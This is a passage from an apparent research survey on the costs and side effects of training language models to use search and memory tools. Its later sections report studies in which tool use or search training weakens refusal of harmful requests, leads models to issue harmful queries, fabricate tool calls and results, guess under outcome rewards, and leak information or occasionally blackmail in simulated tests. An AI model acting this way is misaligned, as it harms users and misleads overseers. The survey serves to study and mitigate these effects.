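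A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these questions scored 32.3 on FRAMES, a test of multi-step search, while one trained on 150,000 existing questions scored 26.2. The same approach can work on a company's own documents. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used synthesized questions to train a model to search legal contracts, and exact match on held-out questions rose from 60% to 69%.

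*MemTrain* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) added a training stage that needs no questions. A program joins Wikipedia passages into a long document and hides every occurrence of one name or number. The model reads the document in chunks, rewrites a short memory after each, and then must supply the hidden name or number from the memory alone. A second exercise tests whether a memory from partway through still holds details from earlier chunks. The memory is text in the context, not an external store, but the training also helped on search tasks.

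| Training | Qwen3 4B, long documents | Qwen2.5 7B, long documents | Qwen3 4B, search | Qwen2.5 7B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled questions only | 65.1 | 55.9 | 21.5 | 23.9 |
| Unlabelled text, then labelled questions | 70.3 | 73.5 | 32.1 | 32.4 |

These gains don't show that a developer needs fewer labelled questions, because both versions went through the same labelled stage. The extra stage also adds a lot of computation, with about 77,000 readings of long documents and 614,000 shorter recall attempts over its 300 steps. When Li and colleagues instead gave the 4-billion-parameter model 300 more steps of labelled training, the extra stage's advantage on long documents shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6.

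Example transcripts are more closely tied to an interface than questions are. *Harness-1* (2026) uses a supervised stage only to teach the model to operate its search interface, before reinforcement learning. Anyone who adopts a different interface has to write new transcripts for that stage or convert existing ones.

### Attempts against a working store

In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into the model's attempts. Chandradevan and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, with 240 questions per step and five attempts per question, or 1.2 million attempts for one model. Each attempt can include up to four searches, so the search engine may have to answer as many as 4.8 million queries.

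Smaller runs are affordable. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on about 20,000 questions. A full run took about 100,000 attempts and cost $120 to $140 in rented computing, or about 0.13 cents per attempt. In the best case, training raised the average exact-match score on seven question sets from 0.092 to 0.352.

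The store has to keep up with all these attempts. An exact search index of Wikipedia needed about 65 gigabytes of memory and timed out under the training load, so Jayadas and colleagues used a compressed index of about 16 gigabytes, which found 96 to 99% of the same passages. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) used eight GPUs to serve the documents and another eight to train the model. Commercial search fees kept them from repeating their roughly 100 runs with live web search instead.

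Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, paid $3.93 an hour for an A100 GPU. The table uses that price to estimate the cost of several runs. These estimates are rough, since newer GPUs cost more and prices vary.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $3.93 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Shemla and colleagues: supervised fine-tuning, 4B-class models | 0.7–0.9 | $3–4 |
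| s3: searcher only, 7B, without the filtering of questions | 9.5 | $37 |
| Tang and colleagues: memory writer, 8B | 27 | $106 |
| Search-R1, 7B, as timed by Jiang and colleagues | 315 | $1,240 |
| Zhao, Ding and colleagues: one search agent, 7B or 8B | 48–800 | $190–3,100 |

Supervised fine-tuning is cheap because the model learns from transcripts of another model's attempts and doesn't have to make its own. Producing those transcripts has a separate cost. At the expensive end, *CRISP* (2026) describes training a much larger search agent on 64 H800 GPUs, which would cost about $250 an hour at the same price per GPU.

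### A store without the answers

Training wastes computing time if the store lacks the documents needed to answer the questions. Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used in most of this research lacked evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions.

Such questions have no effect on training when the model's attempts all fail or all succeed. But a model trained with a plain outcome reward answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, presumably from facts in its weights. Every attempt was correct on 831 of these. On the other 866, nearly a tenth of the training set, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training rewarded guessing by reinforcing whatever the lucky attempts had done.

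The researchers added the missing documents to the store and trained models with four reinforcement learning methods, which differ in how they credit individual searches. When tested on the completed store, models trained on it scored 2.1 to 5.8 points higher than models trained on the incomplete one. Zhao, Ding and colleagues conclude that the store matters more than the training method. However, the best and worst methods differed by 4.9 points on the completed store, so the two choices mattered about equally.

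Deleting the unanswerable questions takes almost no extra work and recovers part of the score lost by training on an incomplete store. With the plain outcome reward, the average score was 43.7 after training on the incomplete store, about 46 with those questions removed, and 49.5 with all the questions and the completed store. The same problem could affect a personal memory if a developer generates questions from a user's full history but trains on a store that holds only some of it.

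### Computing the reward

Comparing an answer with a reference string takes very little compute. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) describes a more lenient method, in which a language model judges every final answer. That would add 1.2 million model calls to a run the size of Chandradevan and colleagues'. *EviBack* (2026) limits the extra calls by calling a second model only when every attempt at a question has failed.

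Exact match takes little compute as a reward, but it can waste training. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions from stored memories on a single GPU, which had room for only four attempts per question. With exact match as the reward, the score for answers was 0 at each of several hundred training steps. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question, so the model learned nothing about answering.

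If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With a 1% success rate, only about 4% of groups of four are useful, compared with 72% of groups of 128, the size earlier work used according to He and colleagues. But larger groups take more computing, and they may not have solved the problem here. Several hundred steps add up to thousands of attempts, so the success rate must have been far below 1%. One likely reason is that the model answered in full sentences, which exact match rejects.

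Replacing exact match with F1, which gives partial credit, produced a usable signal within five steps. Even so, training on up to 212 examples raised F1 only from 0.119 to at most 0.131 on LoCoMo and from 0.141 to at most 0.155 on LongMemEval, and a language model's ratings of the answers barely changed.

All-or-nothing rewards don't always fail in small groups. Jin and colleagues used them with groups of five, as did Jayadas and colleagues, who tested each reward with three random seeds. After at most 180 steps, exact match as the reward gave an average score of 0.271, while two versions of F1 gave 0.305 and 0.307. Exact match came last with every seed, although it partly caught up in the one run that lasted 310 steps.

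The choice of reward also affected how many tokens the model used per attempt. In the longest runs, the model trained on F1 alone fell from about 6,400 tokens per attempt to 3,700, while the model trained on exact match still used about 6,000.

### Tuning and failed runs

A published training time usually covers one successful run. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) gives a more realistic budget of five to fifteen candidate runs for each setting, with 16 GPUs for reinforcement learning in each parallel line of work. At $300 per run, each setting would cost $1,500 to $4,500.

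Some of those runs will fail. Zhao, Ding and colleagues had to choose a separate learning rate for each method to keep training from collapsing. When they repeated a set of 9,000 or 15,000 questions several times, at least one method still collapsed in the second half of training. Scores usually peaked in the first half, so a developer who tests the model regularly can stop early and save computing time.

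Testing also takes a lot of compute. Jayadas and colleagues saved a copy of the model every ten steps and ran each copy on 51,713 questions. A full run therefore required about 1.6 million answers, 16 times the number of training attempts. A developer could use a much smaller test set, but the comparisons would be noisier.

A new base model can invalidate earlier tuning. One method in Zhao, Ding and colleagues' experiments, which rewards each search for making the correct answer more probable, scored 49.1 with Qwen3 8B but 29.7 with the base version of Qwen2.5 7B. That base model also couldn't reliably write calls in JSON, a common data format, so training with such calls failed completely. Jayadas and colleagues' pilot on an older model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the wrong result about which reward was weakest. They also had to switch training software because the old package didn't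 support Qwen3.5.

Tuning the prompt takes fewer resources than training and can improve results more. Before any training, Jayadas and colleagues replaced a long system prompt with a short message, which multiplied the untrained model's exact match by 6.6. Choosing among 12 versions of the short prompt multiplied it by about another 1.7. A developer who skips this step may credit training with gains that a better prompt would have provided.

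### What training can save

Training can also make a model cheaper to use, because a model that has learned its tools can do without their descriptions, which take up space in every prompt. Shemla and colleagues tested this with 23 tools for managing industrial equipment. They trained two models on about 1,700 examples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had produced with access to the descriptions, and then left the descriptions out. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in fewer bits to save memory.

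Removing the tool descriptions shortened the prompt by 94.7%, from about 2,400 tokens to 128. The trained Gemma 4 model still chose tools better than an untrained copy that could read the descriptions, with an F1 score of up to 0.65 compared with 0.47. The untrained copy scored 0 without them. Shemla and colleagues tested plans for 30 scenarios but not their execution, and they didn't test a trained model that could also see the descriptions.

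The adapter's rank, which sets its size, affected both planning and general knowledge. The researchers measured general knowledge with 100 multiple-choice questions, but only at two ranks.

| Gemma 4 adapter | Plan quality, 1–5 | Tool-choice F1 | General questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, descriptions in the prompt | 2.88 | 0.47 | 84% |
| Rank 8 | 3.77 | 0.56 | 69% |
| Rank 16 | 3.81 | 0.63 | – |
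| Rank 32 | 3.88 | 0.65 | 67% |
| Rank 64 | 3.83 | 0.63 | – |

Shemla and colleagues read this as a trade-off in which rank 32 is best for planning and rank 8 preserves knowledge better. The evidence that rank 8 preserves knowledge better is weak, because the difference is two questions out of 100. Plan quality is also noisy, and another run at rank 32 scored 3.60. The loss of 15 to 17 points on the knowledge questions at either rank is much clearer. Qwen3 4B fell further, from 75% to 46%.

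Each training run took less than an hour and cost under $4. The whole study cost about $62, of which $44 went to measuring the loss of general knowledge, so when fine-tuning is this cheap, the evaluation can cost more than the training.

This kind of model is also the least modular with respect to its tools. A developer can normally add a tool by describing it in the prompt, but a model that never sees tool descriptions needs more training to learn about a new tool.

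### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose training costs $3,000 in total, including tuning, and removes 2,000 tokens from each prompt. At $0.50 per million tokens, the saving per query is

2,000 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.001

The developer needs 3,000 / 0.001 = 3 million queries to recover the cost before the next retraining. If a new base model replaces the old one every four months, the developer needs about 25,000 queries a day. The table changes one assumption at a time.

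| Assumption | Gain per query | Queries to break even | Queries per day over four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.001 | 3 million | 25,000 |
| Token price is half as high | $0.0005 | 6 million | 50,000 |
| Server reuses repeated prompt text at a 90% discount | $0.0001 | 30 million | 250,000 |
| Training adds 5 correct answers per 100 queries, each worth $0.20 | $0.01 | 300,000 | 2,500 |

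The discount matters because tool descriptions are identical in every prompt, so a server can easily process them once and reuse the result. Falling token prices also slow the payback. If the price halves every four months, a developer with 25,000 queries a day needs nearly seven months to recover the $3,000, and by then the model is due for replacement.

If training improves accuracy, it can be worthwhile even when the model will handle far fewer queries. The 5-point gain in the table is about what Jiang and colleagues measured when they trained a separate searcher. But the developer has to compare the trained model with the untrained models available at the time. In the function-calling tests of Tajdini and colleagues, the untrained Qwen3.5 model easily beat the best trained version of the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5 model.

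### Lifetime cost

Over the life of a system,

lifetime training cost = (cost of one training run) × (number of runs)

The model must be trained once initially and again after every later change that forces retraining. A system that loses modularity through training therefore needs another run each time someone replaces a part that the model depends on.

In another hypothetical example, a system runs for two years. The developer replaces the answering model five times and changes the interface four times, each on a different date. Each training run costs $3,000.

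| Design | Runs | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model calls the tools and answers | 1 + 5 + 4 = 10 | $30,000 |
| The same, with code that translates calls for new interfaces | 1 + 5 = 6 | $18,000 |
| Separate trained memory model, frozen answering model | 1 + 4 = 5 | $15,000 |
| Separate memory model with translating code | 1 | $3,000 |
| Prompted frozen model | 0 | $0 |

Saving $0.001 on each of 25,000 queries a day adds up to about $18,000 over the two years, enough to cover six runs but not ten. This comparison leaves out the computation that the separate memory model adds to every query, the programmer's time spent translating code, and the cost of the prompted model's longer prompts.

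The multiplication overstates the cost when later runs can reuse earlier work. Questions with answers can be reused after a change of model or interface. Transcripts can be reused with a new model, and a program can sometimes convert them to a new interface. The attempts, the scoring and much of the tuning have to be repeated. Software can reduce the labor. The library that Lyngkhoi and colleagues built has components for detecting failures, turning them into training data, retraining the model and testing it before release. However, they evaluated these components separately, not as a complete cycle.

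Improving the memory store instead of the model's weights avoids many of the repeated training runs. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a system that only adds to its memory. The memory system was faster on all three benchmarks, and on one it finished in 10.5 hours, against 19.5 for reinforcement learning. A later model may be able to use the same memory, though a new model sometimes benefits less from notes it inherits than from its own.

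### Where the trade-off doesn't apply

A model provider can train once for many customers. If 1,000 customers each send 3,000 queries, together they reach the 3 million queries in the first example, while a single customer would save only $3. The provider trains every new model anyway and decides when its own interface changes. Teaching the model to use a fixed memory tool, such as Anthropic's, probably adds little to the cost of that training. Customers then get the trained skill without paying for their own training run, but they depend on the provider to keep the interface stable.

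Losing modularity also matters little when a training run is very cheap. Shemla and colleagues' training would pay for itself after about 3,200 queries at the illustrative token price, so a developer could repeat it after every change to the tools. Checking each new version for lost abilities would be harder than retraining.

Some systems rarely change. A small model on a device without a network connection may keep the same tools and memory store for years, and its developer may have no larger model to prompt instead. In that case the developer pays for one training run, and the decision to fine-tune depends on whether the trained model is good enough for the job.

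## Effects on refusal, general ability and the habit of searching

Training a model to call a memory tool can also change behavior unrelated to memory. The model may refuse fewer harmful requests, do worse at other tasks, or call tools it doesn't need. The cause could be the tool in its context, the change to its weights, or its practice at one particular skill, since it differs from an ordinary chatbot in all three ways.

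A different comparison isolates each effect. Giving a tool to a model that wasn't trained to use it shows the effect of the tool alone. Fine-tuning a model on something other than tools shows the effect of fine-tuning. Comparing a search-trained model with its parent (the same model before that training) while both have the search tool shows what the training adds. A developer who prompts a frozen model faces only the effect of the tool.

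### A tool without any training

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web without retraining them. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused on one of two benchmarks. The last column is for a publicly available copy of the model with its refusal behavior removed, tested without retrieval.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web, with a safety prompt | Refusal removed |
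|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 | – |

Every model refused less often once it could search. A safety prompt, which told the model to consider ethical problems before searching and to check its answer afterwards, helped three of the five models. Yu and colleagues also report that models with retrieval often behave less safely than copies altered to remove refusal. Measured by refusal rate, this holds for several models on their two social bias benchmarks, but on both benchmarks of harmful requests every model with retrieval refused at least as often as its altered copy.

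The effect also appears in much stronger models. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept images as well as text, giving them tools to zoom in on an image, label its contents, read text in it or run code on it. With the tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for every model on all three benchmarks. The share rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 13.6% to 18.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 38.7% to 51.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo.

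The content of the tool results seems to matter less than the act of calling a tool. When Takehi and colleagues replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate was 34.2%, compared with 34.0% for the real tool. Failures were also more common after more calls, but this is weaker evidence because the models chose how many calls to make and may have made more on requests that were harder to judge. In a more direct test, repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer lowered the failure rate by 7.6%, which fits the researchers' explanation that a long series of tool results buries the harmful request.

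Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a different cause in text models in *Tool Specifications Matter*. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% once its context also contained a role description, instructions for using tools and the tool descriptions. To find out which of these was responsible, they measured how well the model's internal state separated harmful requests from harmless ones, using the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5.

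| Context given to Llama 3.1 8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| Chatbot with unrelated text of the same length as the full agent context | 0.916 |
| Adding the role description | 0.933 |
| Adding the instructions for using tools | 0.891 |
| Adding the tool descriptions in JSON | 0.740 |
| The same tool descriptions in plain text | 0.885 |
| JSON descriptions with the words replaced by nonsense | 0.776 |

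The JSON format did more damage than the meaning of the descriptions. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use taught models to associate this format with taking action. If they are right, even the effect of the tool alone comes from training, which the model's provider did before any developer added a memory.

### Training a model to search

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after search training. With a search tool but no training, models gave harmful answers up to twice as often as without search. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, they did so at up to three times the original rate. Because both figures are maximums, they don't show how much of the harm comes from the tool and how much from the training, but they suggest that each contributes.

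In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. They used PPO and GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 3B. They then gave the trained models and the original models 871 harmful requests. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how firmly it refused, how safe the answer was and how safe each search query was. Its scores agreed closely with human ratings of 100 requests.

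With no further intervention, the trained models refused as firmly as their parents (92.5% against 91.8% for Qwen, and 97.1% against 96.2% for Llama). The trained Qwen kept its parent's habit of turning harmful requests into harmless ones. For example, when asked how to launder money, it searched for the legal consequences of money laundering. Llama did not fully keep this habit, and with web search it wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases despite its high refusal score.

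When the researchers made the models search before they could refuse, even the parents' scores fell, so searching first lowers scores even without search training. The trained models' scores fell further, and their queries were up to about 69% less safe than their parents'. In the money-laundering example, the parent made a safe search and stopped, while the trained model made three harmful searches, each about a different step of the process. The pattern held across all 16 combinations of model, training method and search setup, though each combination had only one training run.

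### Why the queries become less safe

When a model answers ordinary questions, a query that repeats the question's key words usually finds the right passage, so the reward encourages the model to mirror the request. Earlier training had taught the model to refuse or reword some requests, but the new reward gives no credit for doing so. Over 200 steps of training, accuracy on ordinary questions rose while the safety of the queries fell. Safety fell more with GRPO than with PPO, which Yang and colleagues attribute to GRPO giving every token in a successful attempt equal credit.

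The reward also encouraged searching. A correct answer scored 1.0 if the reply followed a set format that included a search, and 0.8 if it didn't. A wrong answer in the right format still scored at least 0.2. Jin and colleagues' original recipe had no such incentive, so a model trained with it might search less readily.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the change inside the model. They recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers, as it opened a search for harmful and for harmless requests, and took the average difference between the two groups as a direction. Shifting the parent models' states along this direction raised the safety of Qwen's queries from 36.1 to 64.5 and of Llama's from 27.6 to 54.5, so the direction influences what the models search for. For Qwen, the most effective direction came from comparing the same harmful requests with and without the forced search. After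 200 training steps, the trained models' states lay about 2.5 times further toward the harmful end than their parents' did.

They used this measurement as a training penalty:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 16 × max(0, cos(h, d))

Here d is the harmful direction, h is the internal state of a frozen copy of the parent when it reads the attempt up to the start of the search, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. The penalty applies to the text before the search query. Even on ordinary training questions, about 10% of Qwen's searches and 14% of Llama's fell on the harmful side, with an average cosine of about 0.04. At that average, the penalty is 16 × 0.04 = 0.64, so a correct answer would earn 0.36 instead of 1.

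With this penalty, Qwen 7B and Llama 3B returned to their parents' level of query safety and lost little accuracy on ordinary questions. The penalty added 0.3% to the compute of each training step and needed no harmful examples. Adding 8,000 harmful examples gave no further improvement, and a penalty based on a random direction had no effect.

The parents' level is a modest target, because their queries scored 36.1 and 27.6 before the researchers shifted their internal states. Yang and colleagues tested the penalty only against the forced search they designed it for, and someone who knew about the penalty might find a way around it. They didn't test safeguards that commercial services may add, such as filters on requests and answers. The direct risk is probably smaller for a personal memory, because someone's own notes rarely contain instructions for a crime. The risk would be larger if the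 model could also search the web.

### Training on other agent tasks

Supervised fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks can also weaken refusal. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on transcripts of web browsing or coding. They tested every model as an agent before and after training, so the change reflects the training, not the presence of tools. The table gives percentages of harmful tasks.

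| Model | Web: refused | Web: completed | Code: refused | Code: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8 → 7.9 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 43.4 → 66.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 3.2 → 4.8 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 63.3 → 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.2 → 12.7 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 58.3 → 86.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 40.1 → 37.0 | 30.1 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 19.9 → 3.2 | 50.2 → 77.8 |

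Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but some of that increase came from greater skill. Llama's success on harmless web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%, and a model that can hardly use a browser can't complete many harmful web tasks either. The refusal rate is a better measure of willingness to do harm. It fell for all five models on code, but on web tasks it fell only for Llama and rose for the other two.

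In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), general instruction-following data weakened refusal far more than data for a specific task. Alpaca, one of the instruction sets, weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs and raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. Most models fine-tuned on task data stayed within a few points of their parent models. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Repeating a run with a different random seed could change compliance by as much as 26 points, so a safety test of one trained copy is weak evidence about another. Memory transcripts resemble task data in their narrow format, but Hahm and colleagues found that narrow agent data isn't always safe.

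Fine-tuning on tool use may affect behavior other than refusal. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B in simulated situations where it had a motive to leak information. Before fine-tuning, the model leaked in 4.6% of cases. It leaked in 15.5% after training on harmless synthetic transcripts of tool use, and in about 24% after training on transcripts produced with adversarial instructions, even when the researchers had filtered out the harmful actions. Blackmail stayed below 3%, and the models showed no scheming in separate tests.

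### What fine-tuning does to general ability

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from. The fine-tuning covered mathematics, programming and estimating the nutritional content of meals. Scores for general abilities, such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage, fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

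That average gives equal weight to 11 measures, and two of them fell by more than 75 points. Both come from the nutrition models, which almost stopped replying in the user's language and often assigned nutritional values to text unrelated to food. Without these two measures, the average drop is 23.7 points. None of the 19 models had learned to use tools, so these results show how much supervised fine-tuning can damage a model, but not how much memory training does.

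The closest evidence on tools comes from *LoKI* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2025), which tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers had fine-tuned with LoRA on function calls.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on function calls |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 65.8 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending) | 73.9 | 46.8 |
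| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.3 | 60.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.8 | 72.8 |

The scores fell by 16.1% of their original values on average, mostly because of HellaSwag and WinoGrande. WinoGrande questions have two options, so guessing should score about 50, and a score of 42.8 suggests that many replies weren't in a format the scoring program could read. Common sense therefore probably declined less than the scores did, but a developer whose software expects a certain format would still see the same failures.

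Reinforcement learning on tool use did less damage in one direct test. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO to reason before calling tools, and its IFEval score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Houliston and colleagues' lookup models also lost little general ability, while Shemla and colleagues' models, which had to absorb the tool descriptions, lost much more general knowledge. The amount of material the weights have to absorb may explain these differences better than the fact that the training involved tools.

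Specialized training can also impair tool use. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), heavy training in theorem proving reduced a model's accuracy on function calls from 89.4% to nearly zero. Training on 100 transcripts of tool use in theorem proving then substantially improved its general function calling, so the specialized training had probably suppressed the skill without erasing it. Developers who teach a model to call memory tools and then specialize it in another field should therefore retest its memory calls.

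### Searching too much or too little

Outcome rewards don't penalize unnecessary searches. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *SAAS* while training a model to search. By step 50, the model almost never answered without searching. The share of searches it made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. Meanwhile, the share of questions it could answer from its own knowledge rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

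Charging a fixed price for each search didn't solve the problem. The model saved on searches it needed as well as those it didn't, its accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, and training collapsed at around step 250. Tang, Yang and colleagues therefore made the price depend on the question:

1. The model attempts each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on.
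2. If enough of the attempts without search succeed, every search on that question carries a small penalty.
3. If only attempts with search succeed, the penalty applies to searches beyond the smallest number that any successful attempt used.
4. If the results are unclear, there is no penalty.

The penalty starts only after the model has learned to search, and it applies only to attempts with a fully correct answer. For example, suppose the penalty is 0.1 per extra search, and three attempts answer a question correctly with one, two and four searches. If no attempt succeeds without searching, the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.7. With Qwen2.5 7B, this method averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1. A method that rewards individual searches reached 49.8% but averaged 2.19 searches.

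Personal facts are never in the weights, so a memory model can answer fewer questions without searching. Searching again after finding the right note would still waste time, and failing to search is more serious because the model can't answer from its weights instead.

Missed searches are harder to count than needless ones. *Search Wisely* (2025) tests for needless searches by stopping the model just before a search and asking it to answer from what it already has. If the answer is the same as the one it gives after searching, the search was unnecessary. It counts a search as missed whenever a step without one produces a wrong answer, which overstates the problem because some of those errors would have happened with a search too. Missed searches do happen, though, as in the Llama models that stopped searching altogether.

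### Calling tools that don't exist

Training can also lead a model to call tools it doesn't have. Yin and colleagues wrote questions that each needed a specific tool, such as what time it is in a particular place, and gave the model either no tools or one irrelevant tool. The right response was to say it couldn't help. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 7B invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The last column is the average reward on a separate test of tool use.

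| Version | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool | Skill with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, then trained to prefer honest replies | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. They found the same trend after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, with no tools. In the table, however, the model trained without reasoning also learned much less about using tools, so its lower rate of invented calls could come from weaker training as well as from the missing reasoning.

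For a memory system, this means removing the store may not restore the behavior the model had before training. If the memory server is offline, the model might invent a lookup and its result, which would look like a real memory to the user. Telling the model not to use tools outside the list reduced the rate of invented tools only from 90.2% to 87.5%. The problem depends on the model, though. Qwen3 8B, a newer model without this extra training, invented tools in only about 5% of cases when none were available.

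### When the store has no answer, or the wrong one

Search can make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer, even with no training. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on answerable and unanswerable questions, such as who won a World Cup that hasn't been played. With search, the share of answerable questions they got right rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions on which they declined or expressed doubt fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the other eight lost 2.5 points on average. Search results that included a statement that the answer was unknown made the models more likely to decline.

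Training with an outcome reward adds to the problem, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0 while a lucky guess earns 1. *EchoSpec* (2026) therefore puts a price on wrong answers. In the simplest version of this idea, a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model that is right with probability p expects to earn

p − c × (1 − p)

and should answer only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If c is 0, it should always guess. If c is 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

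However, the usual calculation of the advantage can cancel this penalty, a problem that *EchoSpec* also identifies. In the earlier GRPO example with two correct attempts out of five, the advantages stay the same if each wrong answer scores −3 instead of 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. The penalty matters only when some attempts in the group also decline.

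Wrong information in the store during training can cause the opposite problem. *SOAR* (2026) replaced correct passages with misleading ones in 5% of the training examples, choosing questions that the model could answer from its weights. The model trained with the Search-R1 method learned to rely less on the store, and its rate of making up evidence rose by 2.15%, compared with 0.33% for a method that accounts for where information comes from. If a developer trains on a user's notes without first checking for outdated entries, the model may therefore learn to ignore the good ones as well.

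### Comparing the remedies

The remedies below address different problems, and the results come from different models and tests.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the harmful search direction (Yang and colleagues) | Query safety back to the parent's level | 0.3% more compute per training step |
| Safety examples mixed into training, with a reward for safe queries (Zhan and colleagues) | Over 90% fewer harmful answers from a 7B model | Harmful requests to train on and a language model to judge the replies |
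| Updating only selected weights (*LoKI*) | General ability falls by 1.2% instead of 16.1% | A one-time analysis of each base model |
| Parent model answers after reading the fine-tuned model's reply (Tang, Hua and colleagues) | Recovers 94% of the lost general ability and keeps 92% of the new skill | Two replies per question |
| Safety check using plain-text tool descriptions (Pan and colleagues) | Refusal of harmful requests rises from 23.8% to 70.6% | An extra check on each request |

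The simplest way to limit forgetting is to use an adapter that the operator can switch off. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) loads a separate adapter of about 24 megabytes for each task and leaves the base model frozen. *Activated LoRA* (2025) uses adapters that take effect only from the point in the text where the program invokes them. The base model could read the conversation, the adapter could write a memory call, and the base model could then write the answer. *Activated LoRA* doesn't test whether the base model can choose when to invoke an adapter, which it would need to do to start its own memory searches. Adapters also don't make the searches safer, because the harmful queries that Yang and colleagues found would come from the adapter while it was switched on.

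Penalties during training work better when they target the unwanted behavior than when they discourage every call. The fixed penalty on searching failed, while the penalty that depended on the question and the one based on the harmful direction kept the model accurate. A developer has to apply the penalty again in each training run, including after a change to the interface or the base model. For a new base model, the harmful direction would also need to be measured again, since it is computed from that model's internal states.

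Mixing in other data has had uneven results. Zhan and colleagues shuffled safety examples in with ordinary questions and kept accuracy close to that of a model trained on questions alone. But the safety examples had their own rewards, for safe and helpful answers and for safe queries. Using broader data alone is less reliable. *CapTrack* (2026) found that models did not consistently forget less after post-training on general data than after post-training on legal data. It did not test a mixture of the two, which might do better.

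Training a separate memory model leaves the answering model's general ability intact, because the answering model's weights don't change. The answering model's refusals are less well protected because it still reads text from the store, and the models tested by Yu and colleagues refused less after retrieval even though their weights hadn't changed. The separate searcher can also learn to write queries that mirror harmful requests, since its reward still depends on finding correct answers, so a developer who chooses this design would need to check the queries as well as the final answers. Repeating the user's original request just before the answer, as Takehi and colleagues did, is easy to add and needs no training.
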